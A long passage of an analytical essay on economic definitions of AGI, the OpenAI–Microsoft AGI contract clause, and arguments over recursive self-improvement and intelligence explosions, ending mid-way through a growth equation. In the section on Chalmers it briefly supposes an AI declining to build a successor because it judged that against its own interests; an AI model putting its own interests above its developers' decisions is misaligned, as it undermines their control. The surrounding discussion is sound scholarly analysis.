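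### The case for an economic test

The strongest reason to prefer an economic definition is that outsiders can observe the results. Governments already collect figures on wages and employment, and companies report their revenue. An employer who replaces staff with AI also has a good financial reason to check that the AI does the work.

An economic test also covers parts of a job that other tests miss. Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people do a hundred things a day that require judgement and knowledge picked up on the job. These tasks vary from day to day, even for the same person, so developers could not automate a single job by building a fixed set of skills into a model. Testing whether a system can hold down a job for a year covers these tasks without requiring the tester to list them.

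The results also help people make decisions. A bookkeeper deciding whether to retrain needs to know whether AI can keep books and what it costs, not whether the same system can prove theorems. A government planning for unemployment needs similar information.

### The case against it

Wages and employment show what people use AI for, but the definition in OpenAI's Charter is about what AI can do. A definition based on use would have the advantage of being observable, but it would be slightly different from the one OpenAI wrote.

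Alexander calls the delay between the two the "diffusion gap". He measures it from the time AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to the time it actually does half of them. He thinks there is a 25% chance the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance it will be under ten. He estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in them. AI might spread faster because it could install itself and train staff, but regulation could hold it back for longer.

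Patel is sceptical of this explanation and calls the supposed lag "cope for missing capabilities", meaning that if firms don't use AI for a job, the most likely reason is that it can't do the job. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* instead distinguishes between inventing a technology, developing useful products from it, and the spread of those products. Electricity, for example, was of little use to a household until someone invented appliances.

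Both explanations can be right, for different employers. One of Alexander's readers, who works close to the public sector, described an office that blocks ordinary chatbots and provides only a limited one of its own. The reader once saved about half an hour by using Claude on a personal laptop to look at some public data. The lack of AI in that office is no evidence about what AI can do. But if thousands of firms freely tried a system for some job and gave it up, Patel's explanation would be the better one.

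The delay between AI being able to do most knowledge work and actually doing it could be so long that a test based on actual use would give no useful warning. Alexander's median estimate is that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to obviously surpassing the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years. His median estimate for the delay is ten years. If both estimates are right, AI will surpass the top geniuses in most fields while people still do most knowledge work.

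Employment might not fall much even after AI can do all human work. In Restrepo's model, people keep working for wages because compute is scarce and is sometimes better used elsewhere. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* argues that people would keep some jobs even if AI outperformed them at all mental and physical labour. AGI could therefore have arrived even if there were still full employment.

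The price of work also shifts once machines do it. In *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, ParrotRobot (2025) noted that more than half of the people in England used to work in agriculture. Machines have since taken over much of that work, but nobody would say that they outperform humans at most economically valuable work, because farming is now a small part of the economy. ParrotRobot would therefore let the economy adjust before asking whether AI can do more than half of the work, measured by its new value.

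Another commenter preferred today's values, arguing that if somebody in 1800 could ask us what share of our economy goes to mechanised farming, the answer would be tiny, as it would be for top hats. The person might then conclude that neither would matter to humanity. ParrotRobot replied that with today's values, ordinary software might pass the threshold gradually over 50 years, without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived.

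Today's values are more practical for a test because testers can list jobs and their wages now, while nobody knows what the list will contain after the economy adjusts. With adjusted values, AI could also take over one occupation after another and never reach half of the total value, because each occupation loses value as its work becomes cheap.

Measuring economically valuable work by wages leaves out unpaid work. Einstein published his 1905 papers, including the one on special relativity, while working at the Swiss patent office. A count by wages would have included his patent examination but not his physics. Measuring by wages also gives almost no weight to work that few people do, such as AI research, even when that work pays well.

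### Three invented systems

Imagine a country that pays $1,000 billion a year in wages, of which $600 billion is for knowledge work and $400 billion for physical work. AI research and development accounts for $1 billion of the knowledge work. Three AI systems are available, and each is better than people at the work it can do:

- **Ledger** does 95% of knowledge work, measured by wages, but no AI research and development.
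- **Tuner** does all AI research and development but little else.
- **Polymath** does all intellectual work.

Ledger does work worth $570 billion, or 57% of all wages, so it meets the Charter's definition. It also passes a 90% threshold for knowledge work if we count by wages. But it does not meet the definition that requires all intellectual work, and it cannot design a better version of itself.

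Tuner does work worth little more than $1 billion, about 0.1% of all wages, so it meets none of the definitions of AGI in the table below. Even so, it can do everything AI researchers do to improve AI, which is what the self-improvement loop needs to begin.

| System | Charter definition | 90% of knowledge work, by wages | All-intellectual-work definition | Could start the loop by doing AI research |
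|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tuner | No | No | No | Yes |
| Polymath | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Polymath meets the all-intellectual-work definition in every country, but whether it meets the Charter's definition depends on how much of a country's paid work is knowledge work. If knowledge work accounted for only $450 billion of the $1,000 billion paid for all work, Polymath would do less than half of paid work by value and fail the Charter's definition. It would also fail if it only matched people, because the Charter requires a system to outperform them. So meeting the all-intellectual-work definition does not guarantee that a system meets the economic one either.

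Real systems are unlikely to separate AI research from other work so sharply. AI research involves programming, mathematics and writing, so a system as good at it as Tuner would probably be useful in many other jobs. Ledger is odd too, because it could write software for a bank but not for an AI laboratory. It is easier to imagine a version of Ledger that does routine programming well but cannot choose which experiments are worth running.

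Ledger could also speed up AI progress without doing any research, because the money it earned could pay for more chips and more human researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include this route in one of their models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where higher output pays for more compute, which leads to more capable AI and then to higher output again. They expect this loop to be slower across the whole economy than the loop through AI research, but they think it is already operating inside AI companies. The size of its effect depends on investment and chip production, which the Charter's definition doesn't cover.

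A system could therefore meet the economic definition without being able to start the self-improvement loop, or start the loop without meeting the definition. This mismatch arises because the economic definition weights occupations by their share of total wages. That is reasonable for most purposes, but AI research could affect all the other occupations while accounting for a thousandth of total wages.

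### How AI research could speed up while the economy does not

Ledger and Tuner are artificial cases, but Cunningham and colleagues built a similar division into a model of AI progress. In the simpler version of their model, a single quantity represents AI's capability. Better algorithms increase this capability, which in turn helps AI find still better algorithms. The same capability also raises economic output, so if AI rapidly became better at research, it would rapidly become more useful everywhere.

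They then split this quantity in two. "Narrow" capability is whatever helps AI to improve algorithms, and "broad" capability is whatever helps it to produce other things of economic value. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability helps to find the next improvement. Whether research keeps accelerating by itself therefore depends only on narrow capability. AI could be very bad at running a hotel, for example, without slowing this acceleration.

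Broad capability may not accelerate along with algorithmic efficiency. If every 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by a fixed percentage, the two accelerate together. But that percentage could shrink as the algorithms improve, and if it shrinks fast enough, AI research speeds up while the rest of the economy does not. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this could happen if developers lacked the data to train AI in other kinds of practical work. They find it plausible that AI would surpass people at improving algorithms before it surpassed them at other work, because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

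An AI system that rewrites a program to run faster can time the new version and know within minutes whether the change worked. A system that advises a company on a merger may have to wait years for the result, and even then nobody knows what would have happened without the merger. The first task therefore offers far more chances to learn from mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues call the clean split a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would more plausibly cover many tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. This would have some effect on the economy, though a very uneven one, and progress might eventually spread to tasks that are harder to check. The model shows that the two kinds of progress can separate, but not how likely this is. By the authors' own rough calibration, AI research has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration.

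If they did separate, figures for employment and economic growth would be poor evidence of what was happening inside AI laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues define a more direct standard, R&D automatability, which AI meets when it can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at an equal cost. As with other jobs, regulation or slow adoption could keep human researchers employed even after AI can do their work. Tuner would meet this standard if it cost no more than the researchers, but Ledger would not.

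### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For almost seven years, a contract worth billions of dollars depended on when OpenAI achieved AGI. In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment by Microsoft and planned to cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. As Willison recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened.

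The contract became public in 2026 as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page document repeated the Charter's definition almost word for word. The only change, from "systems" to "a system", suggests that OpenAI could not have met the definition by combining the abilities of several specialised systems. The definition still did not specify how to measure "most" or which humans to compare with.

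OpenAI alone could decide whether it had achieved AGI, and a declaration could have freed it from obligations to Microsoft. Nolan writes that Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, based on one high-performing model. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* (2025) summarises a report in *Wired* that the disagreement had also affected an unpublished OpenAI paper on AGI.

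By then the companies had reportedly added a financial test. The Information reported in December 2024 that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 in which Microsoft hoped to earn a similar sum, $92 billion.

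The profit test made sense as protection for investors, because it kept their rights in force until they could expect their money, but it was a poor test for AGI. A system that did all intellectual work would fail it if competitors sold equally good systems and drove the price down to cost. The test was also less precise than a sum of money suggests, since the systems only had to be able to generate the profits, and somebody would have had to forecast whether they could.

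In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even if AGI arrived earlier.

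The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, because OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. It did less to resolve the vagueness, since the announcement named no members and gave no criteria. The companies' chief executives and researchers might not have helped the panel much. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had dismissed claims of an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and OpenAI had written in March 2025 that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The Decoder pointed out that the contract still tied major decisions to a single event.

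The same agreement contained a clearer limit. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds. Engineers can check whether a training run has exceeded such a threshold, although it doesn't measure intelligence.

In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition and the procedure were unchanged. Two months later, they removed AGI from the payment terms. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the percentage as 20% of revenue. Microsoft's licence, now non-exclusive, continues through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concluded that the clause was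 no longer in force. OpenAI's president said in September that AGI had arrived, but the payments no longer depended on whether it had.

### Making a definition enforceable

The companies ended up with dates, a percentage and a cap, all of which an accountant can check. Anyone who puts AGI into a contract, a law or a company policy will face the same difficulties, but can deal with some of them in advance. An economic definition should specify the list of jobs, the unit to count, the year whose wages apply, which people to compare the system with and whether cost matters. Whoever decides whether a system qualifies should have nothing to gain from the answer, and should publish the criteria before anyone has a system to submit. A final date, like the 2030 limit on Microsoft's research rights, keeps the rest of the agreement working if they never reach a decision.

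Some rules may not need to refer to AGI at all. OpenAI and Microsoft could replace AGI with dates because they were dividing money. A rule to guard against runaway self-improvement cannot use dates, because nobody knows when AI will be able to take over AI research. It needs a test of that ability, and the test should not depend on AI researchers' share of the country's wages.

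## Does matching human intellect lead to self-improvement?

The argument that AGI would lead to an intelligence explosion has five premises:

1. The system can do all human intellectual work.
2. AI research is intellectual work.
3. Someone will use the system for AI research.
4. Its research will produce a better AI researcher.
5. Each better researcher will produce another, and the gains will not shrink too fast.

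Any system that can do all human intellectual work satisfies the first premise, and the second is hard to dispute. The other three depend on what people choose to do and on how hard AI is to improve, so testers could not establish them just by examining the system.

### What the definition guarantees

A system that can do all human intellectual work can do AI research, because the definition includes the work of AI researchers. Definitions based on an average person don't guarantee this. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. Genewein and colleagues also set AGI at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be better than people at many tasks, possibly including AI research, but their definition doesn't require this.

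### Whether anyone would use it for AI research

Chalmers used the word "defeater" for anything that stops a system from using its ability to create other intelligent systems. A war could destroy the necessary technology, for example, or governments could ban the research. The AI might also decline to build a successor, because its designers made it reluctant or because it concluded a successor would not serve its interests. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation, in people or in machines, was the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

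He once discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the US government would not try to stop the technology from being developed, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. This was only one conversation, but companies have a similar incentive. A laboratory that pays AI researchers has an obvious use for a system that can do their job, and its rivals may use one if it does not.

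The laboratory must also be able to afford the system. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload by at least 75% a year. At that rate, a system that cost ten times as much as a human researcher would be cheaper than the researcher within two years.

As Yudkowsky (2013) recommended in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, it helps to consider how fast AI could improve separately from people's choices. Otherwise the argument can become circular. Someone says an intelligence explosion doesn't matter because governments would prevent it, and then, when asked whether governments would succeed, says the question doesn't matter because an explosion is impossible.

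### Why matching humans might be enough

Humans already do AI research, so a system that only matches them can speed it up only by being more numerous, faster or cheaper than human researchers. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve. Today's models can already take in several books in seconds. With more compute, a system can think faster or follow more lines of thought at once, and its working memory can be far larger than a person's. Its owner can move it to a better computer, pause it while an experiment runs, or copy it along with everything it has learned. Copies can also share their experience, so if one finds out why a training run failed, the others can have the full record at once. However, Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of someone else's actions is not always enough to learn how to make decisions.

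Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year. It builds a system that exactly matches its average researcher, and it has enough chips to run 10,000 copies at five times human speed. A year has 8,760 hours, so a copy that never rests does 43,800 hours of human work a year, or about 22 researcher-years. Together, the copies do about 219,000 researcher-years of work each year, 219 times as much as the staff.

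No copy is cleverer than the people, but the laboratory now has far more research labour. Progress would not speed up 219-fold, because identical copies may have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, and experiments take time. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, 60 for thinking and programming and 40 for waiting for results. A copy would do the thinking and programming in less than three days but still wait 40 days for results, so the project would finish only about 2.3 times as fast. The laboratory could run more projects at once, but only if it had the compute for their experiments.

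Faster computers could also speed up the design of even faster ones. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of design work, and human-level AI takes over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and so on. These times add up to four years, when speed would become infinite.

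As Chalmers says, the laws of physics rule out infinite speed, but a more immediate weakness of the argument is that it leaves out manufacturing time. A factory has to make each new chip, and it doesn't speed up because the designers think faster. Yudkowsky published a version of this argument in 1996 and later abandoned it.

The research also has to produce a better researcher, which could mean one that is just as clever but runs faster or on less compute. If the 10,000 copies found a way to run the same system on half the compute, the laboratory could run 20,000 copies on the same chips. Human researchers already make AI more efficient, and a system that can do their work could do so too. The premise is therefore easy to accept if such efficiency gains count as making a better researcher.

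To get from a human-level machine to a cleverer researcher, Chalmers relies on how people are likely to build the first human-level machine. He expects them to use an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because people can't make cleverer babies by getting better at sex. Copying a brain in software is not clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. But if people create human-level AI by machine learning, they can probably improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading models come from machine learning, so this part of his argument applies to them.

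Chalmers finds it implausible that human intelligence is at or near the maximum, or that people can build machines up to their own level and no further, since it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently reached an upper limit. Current models learn largely from human writing and might level off near the ability of the people who wrote it. But developers also reward models for correct answers to mathematical and programming problems, and a model can find a correct answer that no person has written down. Human researchers could also take AI beyond human level themselves, so this step doesn't depend on self-improvement.

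### Chalmers's chain of machines

Chalmers calls a machine that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human "AI+". His "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Getting from AI to AI+ takes one improvement, but getting from there to AI++ may take many, so this part of the argument depends on repeated improvement.

He imagines a chain in which the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator. It can therefore create a machine that its creator could not have created, and this machine exceeds it in intelligence by at least the same ratio. The new machine does the same again. If the chain continues long enough, it reaches AI++.

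The chain of self-improvement depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought this was the most promising assumption for opponents to challenge. If it is false, a 10% gain in intelligence might produce only a 5% gain in the next machine, then 2.5%, and so on.

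To see how much this matters, suppose that the first machine in the chain is 10% more intelligent than its creators, and that 100 times their level counts as AI++. The outcome depends on how fast the gains shrink:

| How the gain changes from one machine to the next | Generations to reach 100 times the starting level | Highest level the chain can reach |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 10% | 49 | No limit |
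| Each gain is 99% of the previous one | 65 | About 17,000 times the start |
| Each gain is half the previous one | Never | 1.21 times the start |

If each gain is half the previous one, self-improvement works at every step, but the total gain is only 21%. If each gain is 1% smaller than the last, the total is still limited, but the limit is far above AI++. Showing that the gains would shrink is therefore not enough to refute the argument. For the argument to work, as Chalmers says, proportionality only has to last until the chain reaches superintelligence.

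The table doesn't show how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take about half a century at one year each, but only about four years at one month each. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that a period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the generations.

It is unclear what "10% more intelligent" means. Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restates it without measuring intelligence. The new version requires an ability that amplifies itself, as programming would if better programmers could build systems that are better still at programming. Improving that ability must also improve others that people care about, such as the ability to do science. This version fits a definition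 of AGI based on work because it compares what systems can do.

But programming might improve without other abilities improving too, much as narrow capability can get ahead of broad capability in the model by Cunningham and colleagues. Chalmers answers that a system that is good at design could build other systems that have the missing abilities. This is plausible for science but less convincing for abilities that are hard to test, because the designer could not quickly tell whether a new system had improved.

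### Yudkowsky on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky treats self-improvement as an investment. An AI uses some of its thinking to become better at thinking, then uses the improved thinking to improve itself again. Whether this process accelerates depends on how much each round improves the AI's thinking.

He illustrates this with the first self-sustaining human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. In Fermi's pile *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

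The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, and without them *k* would have been below one. If the prompt neutrons, which appear at once, had alone given a factor of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return.

Yudkowsky says that he doesn't mean this as an argument by analogy. He uses it to describe what could happen with AI, where some improvements also pay off sooner than others. A better algorithm can go to work as soon as it is ready, but a better chip has to wait for a factory. He calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can keep improving itself quickly without new chip factories. He then contrasts three possibilities:

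- **Fizzle** (*k* below one). Each further gain in ability costs exponentially more thinking. Even millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one, and companies would have no reason to build them.
- **Combustion** (*k* slightly above one). AI joins an economy that already reinvests its discoveries. Growth speeds up gradually, because no single AI contributes more than a small part of the total.
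- **Explosion** (prompt *k* well above one). The first AI that earns a lasting return by improving itself quickly becomes far more intelligent, by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers.

Self-improvement would fizzle out quickly if the return were the natural logarithm of the thinking invested. An AI that invests 1,000 units would get back 6.908. If it then invested the original 1,000 plus those 6.908, it would get back 6.915, and a third round would return almost the same amount.

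One of Yudkowsky's two arguments for an intelligence explosion is that human intelligence evolved without needing exponentially more time for each advance. For example, it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This is weak evidence about AI research, because natural selection and engineers search in different ways. Yudkowsky calls the short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

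His other argument is better. People have reinvested their discoveries in farms, schools and computers, but they have never been able to speed up their neurons or enlarge their brains. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so he expects it to grow much faster than we do. Economic history therefore can't show that the combustion view is right, and it doesn't support an explosion either, because it contains no example of researchers who could make such changes to themselves.

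### Bostrom's equation

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reduced the question to two quantities. "Optimisation power" is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, adjusted for its quality. "Recalcitrance" is how much of this effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the equation that connects them:

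Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

If the AI does most of the design work, its optimisation power should grow with its intelligence. Suppose doubling its intelligence doubles its optimisation power. If recalcitrance stays constant, an AI that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, so its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also doubles each time intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel and intelligence rises at a steady rate.

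Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving an AI, would fall as its intelligence rose, so that an AI twice as intelligent would find each unit of improvement half as hard. It would then improve four times as fast, and its intelligence would become infinite in a finite time. With the numbers he chose, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months. The AI is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start after 17.9 months, and its intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months.

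He used Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to argue that recalcitrance would fall. He supposed that the capacity of AI doubles every 18 months while the design effort stays roughly constant. Each doubling then adds twice as much capacity as the last for the same effort, so the effort per unit of added capacity halves.

Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to double transistor numbers rose eighteenfold. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising, but this does not follow, because recalcitrance is the effort per unit, not per doubling. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-millionfold over those 43 years, so a doubling at the end added about three million times as many transistors as one at the start. The effort per added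 transistor therefore fell to less than a hundred-thousandth of its original level.

His other objection is more serious because it concerns what the model measures. Bostrom's equation is about intelligence, and computers did not become millions of times more intelligent when their chips gained millions of times more transistors. The falling cost of transistors therefore does not show that recalcitrance for intelligence fell. The equation is a useful way to organise the question, but Bostrom's argument from Moore's law does not support the dramatic case.

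### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that self-improvement would then produce the extraordinary growth some predict, and thinks such a claim needs equally extraordinary evidence.

Fast growth often stops, so past growth alone is not enough to show that it will continue. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a well-known model from 1960, the population would become infinite by 2026 if growth continued on the same pattern. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

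Thorstad makes the same complaint about Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had pointed out that Alan Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it concerns Turing's ability as a designer rather than his intelligence, since some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still unable to design a computer. And Turing's machines could not design anything, so they were not a first link in Chalmers's chain. Thorstad is right about this example, which leaves the proportionality thesis with little evidence but doesn't show that it is false.

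Thorstad's main argument against the thesis is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by US regulators. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever works on it.

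The best reply is that research can speed up even while ideas get harder to find, if research effort grows faster than the difficulty. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades because companies spent more and more on research, and people had to supply that extra effort. If AI does the research, each improvement can supply some of the extra effort by making existing copies more productive or letting the laboratory run more of them. Thorstad's examples show that the difficulty rises, but whether AI research effort would rise faster has to be measured.

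Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in compute brought only linear gains in performance. This is a good reason not to assume that machines become more intelligent in proportion to their computing power. But whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. In chess, a given gap in Elo ratings always means the same chance of winning, so steady growth in Elo can take a program from losing nearly every game against a champion to winning nearly every one. For self-improvement, the relevant measure is how much useful research a system can do, which may not rise in proportion to its test scores.

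His final arguments concern bottlenecks and physical limits. He explains that if a process has ten equal parts and only nine of them can go faster, the whole can never become more than ten times as fast. He concludes that supporters of the intelligence explosion idea haven't given enough evidence to make it likely, though he doesn't rule it out.

Much of this criticism targets the very strong claim that machines will quickly become many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) separates this from a weaker version, which it considers much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI in ways that matter for safety. A system doesn't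 have to become a thousand times more intelligent than people to be hard to control. But a defence of the weaker claim can't show that Bostrom's figures, such as his eighteen months, are realistic.

### Whether one mind or a whole economy builds technology

Good pictured a single machine that designs a better one. Vinding objects in *When Machines Improve Machines* that no single mind builds technology. Engineers design machines with the help of earlier machines and depend on an economy for materials, energy and tools. Some of those tools already do calculations that no person could do, yet growth has continued without an abrupt explosion.

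Vinding takes much of this from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who argued in 2010 that self-improving superintelligences already exist, in the form of companies. Intel used teams of people and computers to design its chips. Faster chips gave the designers faster computers, which let them run better simulations and leave more of the work to software. Yet Intel did not pull further and further ahead of the rest of the economy. Naam observed that the percentage growth of large technology companies usually slows as they get bigger, and concluded that a feedback loop doesn't always lead to runaway growth.

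Intel's example does show this, but its loop differs from the one in the argument. Faster chips sped up the simulations but didn't make the engineers think faster. If engineers do a tenth of the work and computers do the rest, even infinitely fast computers can make the whole process only ten times as fast. A system that could do all the intellectual work would remove that particular limit, so the effects of automating part of the work are a poor guide to the effects of automating all of it. Company growth is also a poor measure of research ability. Google's revenue growth can slow because most of its potential customers already use it, even while its engineers get better at their jobs.

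Vinding answers that even if a million times as many agents worked on software, other bottlenecks such as hardware production and energy would soon appear. Overcoming them would require progress across the whole economy, so he thinks the question of whether intelligence can explode amounts to whether the economy can. He would be right if AI could not improve much without more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the possibility that better software alone could sustain self-improvement on a constant amount of hardware. An AI company would then still need the economy to keep its existing computers running, but it would not have to wait for the economy to grow.

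The objection does work against the idea of one program improving itself in isolation. A modern AI company depends on suppliers all over the world, and intelligence alone can't replace them. But the company might be able to improve its algorithms a great deal without replacing its suppliers, and how far it could get with the chips it already has is an empirical question. Vinding and Naam are therefore more persuasive about what would eventually limit an intelligence explosion than about whether one could start.

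### A loop without AGI

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that self-improvement can begin before any machine is as capable as a person, contrary to what nearly everyone in this debate assumes. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as developing training algorithms, searching for better network designs, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. Different AI tools could take over different tasks, and their combined results could improve the next set of tools.

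On this view, the technology as a whole improves. The process could produce an AI agent that rewrites itself, but it would not need one. Drexler thinks such an agent would be harder to build, because its developers would have to fit all the abilities of a research laboratory into a single system, with no gain in performance. He also expects the automation to be gradual. In 2019 he thought that fundamental innovations would depend on human insight for some time, but that even fairly narrow tools could greatly speed up the testing of people's ideas.

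He expected a collection of specialised services, but at AI companies, copies of one general-purpose model now write much of the code and run many of the experiments. A general system may also be better at deciding how the pieces fit together. This suggests which route developers prefer, but it doesn't undermine his main point, because the self-improvement loop needs something that can do AI research, whether that is one system or many.

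Chalmers also noted that a system well below human intelligence could start the chain if it could design a better system. He doubted that such systems existed, because people were the only clear example of anything that could do this. Drexler's version is easier to believe, since people can supply whatever the tools still lack.

A set of narrower tools could therefore start the loop with human help, without a system that meets the all-intellectual-work definition or a specialist like Tuner. Even if a system does meet the definition, an intelligence explosion would still require that someone uses it for AI research, which is likely if nothing prevents it, that its research produces better researchers, and that the gains do not shrink too fast. The main disagreement is about the last two requirements, which apply equally to Drexler's collection of tools.

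Drexler suggests following the automation of AI research itself, as an early sign that the technology is about to advance faster.

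## How to calculate whether AI progress would accelerate

AI progress would accelerate if research effort grew faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. Economists have an equation for comparing the two, and researchers have recently tried to estimate its parameters for AI.

### A growth equation with one exponent

Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a system does with a given amount of compute. As Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, many models of self-improvement use the same equation for how *A* changes over time:

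dA/dt = k·A^r

The left-hand side is the rate at which *A* rises. The constant *k* scales that rate, and the exponent *r* determines how the rate changes as *A* grows. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the rate by 2^r.

If *r* is 1, the rate doubles whenever *A* doubles, so every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth, like that of a bank account with a fixed interest rate. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, though progress doesn't stop. At *r* = 0, *A* rises at a steady rate, and at *r* = 0.5 it rises with the square of time. If *r* is above 1, growth is singular, which means the doubling times shrink so quickly that *A* becomes infinite at a finite date.

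The equation also gives the length of each doubling. In each new doubling, *A* has twice as far to rise as in the last, and it rises 2^r times as fast. The new doubling therefore takes 2 ÷ 2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long. At *r* = 1.2 this factor is about 0.87, and at *r* = 0.8 it is about 1.15. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months:

| Doubling | Months at r = 0.8 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 1.2 |
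|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 6.9 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Third | 7.9 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 9.1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Fifth | 10.4 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 23 |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. The first two take about 11 months at *r* = 1.2 and 13 months at *r* = 0.8, so someone who watched only the first year could hardly tell the cases apart. But ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, take just under three years at *r* = 1.2, five years at *r* = 1 and ten years at *r* = 0.8.

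At *r* = 1.2, *A* becomes infinite after about 46 months. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to actually happen. Something would interrupt the growth earlier, but the equation could still describe a long period of progress before then. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for singular growth, a stricter definition than the usual one, which is accelerating growth.

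### Jones's equation for research

To work out what *r* might be, economists start with how research produces progress. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for this, which has become the usual starting point for models of AI research:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here *L* is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is their productivity.

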